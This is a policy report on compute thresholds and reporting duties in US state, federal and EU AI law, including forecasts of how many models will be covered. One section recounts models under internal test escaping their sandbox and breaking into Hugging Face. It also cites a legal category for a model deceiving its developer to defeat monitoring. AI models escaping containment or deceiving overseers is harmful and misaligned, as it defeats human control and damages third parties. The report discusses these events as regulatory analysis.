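### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to notify the federal government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, report who held the model's parameters and how they were protected, and share the results of adversarial tests.

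The order had no revenue test and no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold was harmless. These omissions were easier to defend than they would be in a stricter rule, because the order mainly required reporting.

The order has had no legal force since its revocation in January 2025, but its main threshold survived. The law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for biological models. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws have an equivalent, so the revocation removed the only one of these compute thresholds aimed at specialized models.

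### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions, almost word for word. These definitions follow the California statute, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

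This creates two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. The legislature explains in its findings that the split is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledges that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation.

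The bill that New York's legislature first passed combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost between $70 million and $130 million at 2024 prices, so the cost test would have excluded some models just above the compute threshold, and more of them each year as prices fell. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced the combined test with California's definitions.

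The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some respects. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research. It prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have legal duties in New York but face no fine under the act for neglecting them.

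Illinois added annual independent audits for large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish the basic report on a new model and to report critical incidents. McDermott describes the bill as applying to large frontier developers, which is true only of its most demanding parts. A start-up that relied on that summary could miss both reporting duties.

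Only California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028.

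### How the laws combine their tests

The states apply their full duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so their laws cover fewer developers than a compute test alone would. The EU's law is wider than a compute test alone, because either the compute presumption or a designation is enough.

The revenue test seems to be the weaker part of the state design. At the prices above, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million to $260 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay with investors' money before it had any revenue, let alone $500 million a year. The start-up's model might be as dangerous as a large company's, and it might have fewer people working on safety. The best defense of the test is that a company without customers usually has less reach, and that even the smaller developers still have to report incidents. This defense seems reasonable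 for a law about publishing documents, but it would be much less so for a law that required safeguards.

The EU and the states also base their tiers on different measures. In the EU, a developer's duties increase when compute passes 10^23 FLOP and again when it passes 10^25. In the states, compute determines whether the law applies and revenue determines how much of it applies, so a developer that goes from 10^26 to 10^28 operations does not move to a higher tier.

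### A presumption or a fixed line

A fixed threshold is simple. California has told its Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to favor ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A rule with exceptions would be harder to apply in advance and harder to verify. The EU's presumption requires officials who can judge technical arguments about a model, and until they decide, nobody can be sure the classification will last.

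But no state official can release the developer of a harmless model from the duties if the model exceeds 10^26 operations, or extend them to a dangerous model that falls short. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. On that figure, those models are not frontier models under any of the three state laws, however capable they are. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish a report at release would apply only to models above it. The European Commission could designate a capable model that fell below the state threshold, if the model had not already crossed 10^25 FLOP.

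The EU's design is in principle a better first-stage filter because it allows evidence about a model to override the compute figure in either direction. Its advantage in practice depends on the Commission having enough skilled staff to notice the models it should designate.

### Fine-tuned versions

When a developer continues to train its own model, all these laws add the new compute to the old. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 8 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in state law. It is harder to say what happens when a company fine-tunes someone else's model.

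In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Those duties cover only the modification. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the one-third ratio never applies to the original developer.

A company that modifies a model can't apply the one-third ratio if it neither knows nor can estimate the original training compute. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the company then uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. If it knows or can estimate the original figure, its limit is about 6.7 × 10^25, and the fine-tuning falls well below that.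 If it can't, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10^24, a twentieth as much, and the same work makes it a provider, so the original developer's secrecy increases its customers' legal burden.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, avoided this by using a fixed amount. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model rather than a derivative of the old one. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

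The current state laws contain no such number. They count the original run together with any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that wording could make a company a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. But the California and New York definitions of a frontier developer refer to the computing power that *the person* has used or intends to use. On the more natural reading, a company that adds 10^22 operations has not used 10^26 and is not covered. The Illinois definition omits those words, so it is less clear whether such a company is covered there.

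### Three developers compared

Three imaginary developers illustrate the effect of these choices. Each has trained one general-purpose language model from scratch and offers it in the EU and all three states. Company A has annual revenue of $5 billion and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model. Company B has the same revenue but used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Company C is a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million and no affiliates, and it also used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. None has persuaded the European Commission to make an exception.

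| Regime and status in December 2026 | A: large, 3 × 10^25 | B: large, 2 × 10^26 | C: start-up, 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | Not covered even when in force | Covered when in force | Covered when in force |
| California SB 53, in force | Not covered | Full duties | Basic duties |
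| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Not covered | Full duties | Basic duties, with no fines under the act |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Not covered | Basic duties and disclosure statement from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Basic duties |

Company A has to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks in Europe, but it is not a frontier developer in any of the three states. Its revenue doesn't change its status in the states, because revenue matters under those laws only after the compute test is met. In Europe, Company C has the same duties as B. Being small would not by itself justify an exception, because the case for one has to be based on the model's characteristics. In the states, C can release a model as large as B's without publishing a safety framework.

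Small changes could move the companies between categories. If C's revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in 2028, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. If B bought C, the change could happen immediately, since affiliates' revenue counts. If C had trained its model only on biological sequences, with 10^24 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, the old federal order would have covered it, but the three state laws would not.

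## Where to set the threshold and how it goes out of date

The compute thresholds in current law, 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three states, are fixed numbers. Training budgets and methods change every year, so even a well-chosen threshold becomes less accurate over time and can cover too many models or miss dangerous ones.

As budgets grow, more developers can afford to cross the threshold each year, many of them with models that are no longer remarkable. As algorithms improve, dangerous capabilities take fewer operations to reach, so a model can have them and still fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold excludes more of the unremarkable models but misses more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Much of the 2026 dispute over 10^25 and 10^26 operations is about which of these errors each side fears more.

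### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by 2028. They reasoned that the world's supply of AI compute limits how many large runs can take place, so they projected the supply first and then divided it among models:

1. They estimated how fast the compute used for AI would grow. Past growth in training compute suggested 6.3 times a year, and an analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1 times.
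2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. They divided training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of it.
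5. They drew models at random until they had used up the compute for each size range, and counted the models above each threshold.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 14–16 a year | 6–35 a year |

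The April 2025 counts are Epoch AI's and cover publicly available models. For both fixed thresholds, the number of models added grows each year. If nobody changed the EU's threshold, it would therefore go from covering about 30 models to well over a hundred in less than four years.

As estimates of how many models the law will cover, these forecasts could be too high, because the EU does not regulate models that companies offer only in other places, such as China, and because some of the models counted make images or video and may not be general-purpose. They could also be too low, because they leave out the duties that companies can take on by modifying a model, and because they rely on a database of notable models that misses some of the less prominent ones.

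The forecast for 10^26 now looks more doubtful than the one for 10^25. It depends on developers continuing to use the growing supply of compute for larger runs, but most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's counts may also be too high, since they rest partly on outside estimates. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. We cannot tell how large either error is from one company's disclosure.

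The steady count for a relative threshold is less of a discovery than it seems, because the method nearly guarantees it. Take a year in which the largest run uses 16% of all training compute, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. Runs within a factor of ten of it share 90% of the compute. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 0.39 times as large as the largest, so the number of such runs is

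0.90 ÷ (0.39 × 0.16) ≈ 14

Total compute does not appear in this calculation, so it could grow a hundredfold without changing the answer. The answer does depend on the largest run's share of training compute. If that share were 40%, only about six models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run.

### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that developers with modest budgets can reach capabilities they couldn't before. The performance effect is that developers with the most compute can also use the more efficient methods to improve their own models. The leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

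Suppose one developer trains with 10^26 FLOP a year, another trains with 10^25, and efficiency triples annually. After a year, each developer's model performs as well as one trained with three times the compute using the old methods, so the follower is still behind. But after a little over two years, the follower can reach the leader's original capability with a tenth of the compute the leader used. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the leader's original model but not the follower's equivalent, even if that capability is dangerous.

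This means that when a dangerous capability appears at a large developer, regulators have a year or two to prepare before smaller developers can copy it, or less if progress speeds up. It also means that a threshold meant to cover only frontier models should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should fall as efficiency improves.

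Both arguments assume that leading developers use their efficiency gains to build better models at the same or greater scale. McCandlish's disclosure suggests this is only partly true, since some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold can therefore miss leading models as well as later copies of them.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly which models these are. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Fable models, the company's most capable public line, used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several of the smaller Opus models used less. He calculates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a new model would need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are about right, a single round of improvements would bring the compute needed for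 a model of that ability down to the states' threshold.

The rate at which thresholds go out of date may also have changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This trend reflects both larger training runs and better methods, and may also reflect more code in the training data, so it does not measure efficiency alone. It is still a reason to distrust any schedule that assumes the same improvement every year.

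### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 but called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a lower threshold for federal rules, which would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block the release of a model that posed grave risks.

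McCandlish's December 4 post gave the technical argument for the change. He wrote that compute had tracked the frontier less closely than people expected and that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss quite capable models. He expects capability to rise faster as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He still regards compute as an important basis of AI development, but he wants rules to account for what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research.

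He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that the company wants rules that burden only others. But Anthropic already has staff who write safety reports, so extra reports would be less of a burden for it than for a newer competitor.

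If efficiency triples every year, lowering the threshold tenfold corrects for about two years of ageing. The EU already applies its strictest duties from 10^25, so a developer that sells its models in Europe has to evaluate most of them anyway.

### The objection that start-ups would be covered

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold in October, when a bill he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

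Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so rules designed for advanced systems would reach much weaker ones. He also argued that the rules would help the companies already ahead, because large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms.

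Four days later, McCandlish's figures weakened the comparison with 10^27. If some of the models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, they were at less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a threshold near 10^27 would not have covered any of them. Sacks could still be right about the very largest runs, because McCandlish's figures concern most of what a single efficient developer released.

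His argument is better when it relies on the word "eventually". At 2024 prices, the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $7 million to $13 million, which many start-ups could raise, and the price keeps falling. His prediction about start-ups would probably come true if compute were the only test. But Anthropic's published proposal also has a company test, and few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. So his objection is strong against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone, but much weaker against one that applies only to large developers.

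On December 7, 2026, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, which would revise SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the threshold to 10^25, place evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general is a co-sponsor, and some OpenAI employees have welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, says its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories. The bill is new, so the threshold in California law is still 10^26.

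### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, and that the company did so voluntarily.

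McCandlish blames the compute threshold. If the two models used less than 10^26 operations, they were not frontier models under the law, and most of its incident rules would not have applied to them. But he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he is unlikely to know first-hand how much compute OpenAI used. Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", a phrase that could refer to compute or to the seriousness of the incident.

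The law's definition of harm could have excluded the incident even if the models were above the compute threshold. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, where a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
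- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A break-in that exposed another company's data but injured nobody does not fit the first three kinds. The fourth is closer, but to apply it the state would have to treat the escape as deception of OpenAI and find that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fourth kind also excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and OpenAI might have invoked that exclusion because the models were under test.

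OpenAI's own request to California concerns the definition of an incident and the stage of development, and does not mention compute. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This change would have covered the break-in directly if the models counted as frontier models.

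Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and California's earlier bill, SB 1047, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047. That bill had the same compute threshold of 10^26, plus a cost test. It defined an incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But because the threshold was the same, SB 1047 would have done better than SB 53 only if OpenAI's models were above 10^26.

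So the definition of harm was probably enough to exclude the incident from SB 53, and the compute threshold may also have excluded it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made the break-in reportable, unless the state classed it as deception. On November 18, the governor's office announced its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, along with next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and its companion SB 27, which would limit compute for AI research, carry out the review's recommendations and in places go further.

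### Updating the number

The simplest remedy is to change the threshold regularly. If AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning assume, it grows almost 17-fold in the two years that a legislature might need to pass an amendment. An agency can act sooner, and the European Commission can already raise or lower the EU's threshold.

California's agencies have less power. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the legislature every year, but the legislature decides. According to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters made concessions to opponents that included removing the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation and excluding models below the compute threshold.

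*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, argues that California can live with this arrangement because its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress can take years to amend a law even when there is general agreement, so ARI wants a federal agency to decide which models and developers a federal law covers. AB 1 supports the point about California, because it put a tenfold cut before the legislature less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

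An agency told to keep the threshold "current" could reasonably raise it as the largest training runs grow or lower it as training becomes more efficient. The law has to state the threshold's purpose, or each update will repeat the argument between Anthropic and Sacks. Developers also need notice of changes, since large runs take months to plan.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A relative threshold moves automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. The number of covered models stays manageable unless the industry becomes much less concentrated, so a regulator can plan its staffing.

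But a developer could not be sure from its own records whether the rule covered its model. It would need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may be keeping secret. A rival's new run could also change whether the model was covered. If the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP, the rule would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Once a rival completed a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 FLOP and the rule would no longer cover the same model, although its capabilities had not changed.

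A relative threshold suits duties meant to monitor the newest and least understood models. It is poorly suited to protecting against a known danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. It also fails to cover an efficient developer's leading model, which might use less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

### Adding a test of capability

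A law could keep a compute threshold and also cover any model that shows a specified ability, as the EU does through designation. This is the most direct way to address the models McCandlish describes. The main difficulty is timing, because evaluators can't test a model until it exists. A compute threshold low enough to require early tests of most plausible candidates would reduce this problem, and models that turn out to be unremarkable would have only light duties.

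Pretraining loss is a middle option between compute and a full capability test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods lower loss, so a limit on loss would not go out of date with each gain in efficiency, as a compute threshold does. Kaplan values loss as a forecast of a model's strength after pretraining but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. A legal limit would also need a common test text, because loss on OpenAI's code cannot be compared with loss on another company's data.

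Governments could also leave the boundary vague. As of September, the White House's 2026 framework for examining models before release had no settled definition of a covered frontier model. One source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government was in effect trusting companies to know when they were making one. A vague boundary avoids a number that goes out of date, and it may work while the arrangement is voluntary and involves few companies. It would be a poor basis for fines, because a company could hardly tell in advance whether it was breaking the law.

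### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the developer the main object of regulation. A company would come under the rules because of characteristics such as its spending on AI research and development, and the rules would cover its conduct as a whole. A developer could not escape them by training a model more efficiently. The rules could also reach unfinished models that the developer uses only internally. In the Hugging Face case, such a law would have applied to OpenAI regardless of the two models' compute, but it would still have needed to define an incident in a way that included the break-in.

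Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes this approach. It has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At $13 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model could meet the single-model test with compute well below Anthropic's proposed threshold.

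A spending threshold goes out of date too, because as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, a company can build a more capable model without spending enough to be covered. A spending test also needs accounting rules for research that a company shares with a partner or subsidiary. It is weakest against an efficient small laboratory, which a compute threshold might catch if the model were large enough.

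Anthropic's proposal combines the two approaches, but the company test mostly determines which developers it covers. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the compute threshold mainly exempts its smaller models. For start-ups, the proposal is narrower than SB 53, even though its compute threshold is lower. A company with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to report critical safety incidents in California today. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run costs $250 million or less.

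## Reporting duties for training runs and compute

A reporting duty requires someone to tell a public body, or the public, about training runs, compute or incidents. It is one of the lightest duties a law can attach to a compute threshold. Most heavier measures depend on it, since officials can't inspect or limit a run they don't know about. Five questions define a reporting duty: who reports, what they report, to whom, when, and who checks the report. Lawmakers tend to answer the first four in detail but say much less about who checks the report.

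The reports differ in how they relate to compute. In the table below, a computing cluster is a set of chips linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one job.

| Kind of report | What it contains | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | A developer's intention to train a model above a given size | Part of the report |
| Report during or after a run | Compute used, security, test results | Part of the report |
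| Cluster report | Existence, location and capacity of a large cluster | Part of the report |
| Public disclosure | A model's uses, limits and assessed risks | Only decides who must publish |
| Incident report | A dangerous event and its circumstances | Only decides who must report |

Notices, run reports and cluster reports are fully compute-based. For public disclosures and incident reports, compute only determines which companies must make them, so a legislature could replace the threshold of 10^26 operations with a list of company names without changing their contents.

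### Notice to the European Commission

Of the AI Act and the three state laws, only the AI Act requires notice of a training run. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Developers allocate their chips before the main pre-training run, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training compute before that run starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decides a year later to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total will be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission.

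The notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider estimated it. The second digit means little because the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so the true total could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If a provider contests the classification, the Commission expects it to include actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises it to add details such as the number of parameters and training examples.

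A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. A provider that is granted an exception must notify the Commission again if the facts supporting it change substantially.

Providers send these notices through EU SEND, a secure platform that also handles incident reports and safety frameworks, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list does not have to include compute figures.

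The EU also has the strongest powers to check what it receives. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

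In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because developers largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. This is a fair criticism of safety reports, but it applies less to compute notices, because the Commission has specified which operations count and how to estimate them.

### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

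The US government came close to adopting a more detailed scheme. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule to carry out the reporting clauses of Executive Order 14110. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a US person or company would have had to notify the bureau if it did either of two things or planned to within six months:

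- train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second at the chip's 16-bit speed, or half as many at its 8-bit speed. The proposal did not specify which speed to use. The larger cluster, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

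Smaller clusters could also carry out a reportable run. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, about a sixth of the cluster threshold, but at the same utilization they would reach 10^26 operations in about six months. A rule that covered only clusters would miss that run. If the rule covered only runs, a company with 100,000 chips could train several models just below 10^26 operations without reporting anything. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that developers can now work at the frontier this way, which makes the cluster report more useful than it was in 2024.

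The process would have had four steps:

1. The company notifies the bureau by January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15, listing what it plans for the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions about the company's training activities, the security of its training and model parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior.
3. The company answers within 30 days, and has 14 days to complete an inadequate answer or seven to clarify one.
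4. If it has nothing further to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters.

Under a quarterly schedule, a company could finish a training run before having to report it. If it decided on April 16 to begin a 70-day run on May 1, the run would end on July 10, five days before the first notice was due. Under the EU's two-week rule, the company would have to give notice by April 30. The delay under the quarterly schedule would rarely matter, though, because companies usually plan runs of this size much further ahead.

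The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a sixth of a full-time job. At $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000, less than 0.1% of the computing cost of a single 10^26 run at 2024 prices.

The proposal's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore wanted to know whether the defense industry could rely on these models and whether the government should stimulate their development, as well as whether they were dangerous. Its announcement also mentioned resistance to cyberattacks and misuse by foreign adversaries. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future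 with Quarterly Reports* (2024) pointed out that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to restrict from export. A company might report less candidly if it expected its answers to affect where it could sell.

The rule never took effect. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final version, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). President Trump then revoked the executive order, which halted both the rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The bureau had used the same powers once, in January 2024, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

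### What the three states ask for

California, New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Compute determines which developers must report, but little of what they report is about compute.

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and types of output, and the model's intended uses and restrictions, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Large frontier developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.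 The required contents do not include the number of operations, the number of chips or the date training began.

This makes the law's threshold hard to enforce. If a developer publishes no report on a model, an outsider can't tell whether the model fell below 10^26 operations or the developer ignored the law. The required reports also wouldn't have shown whether the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were above the threshold, which McCandlish could only infer.

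California law also requires two kinds of reports to the state. Large frontier developers must submit their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This is the closest California comes to requiring reports on unreleased models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life. New York and Illinois impose much the same duties, plus New York's disclosure statement and Illinois's annual audit.

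California has few ways to check any of this. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on accountability and governance, partly because it lacks an audit requirement and a dedicated regulator. It rates transparency slightly higher, as "partial". The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company follows its framework, but the state can enforce this only if someone discovers the falsehood.

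The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the reports omit compute. A developer near the threshold has to estimate its compute anyway to find out whether the law applies.

### What cloud companies could report

A developer that rents chips leaves records with the chips' owner. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that governments use these records as they use banks' identity checks. A cloud company would verify the identity of any customer whose compute use passed a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would update the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim also argued that rented compute is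 easier to control precisely than exported chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

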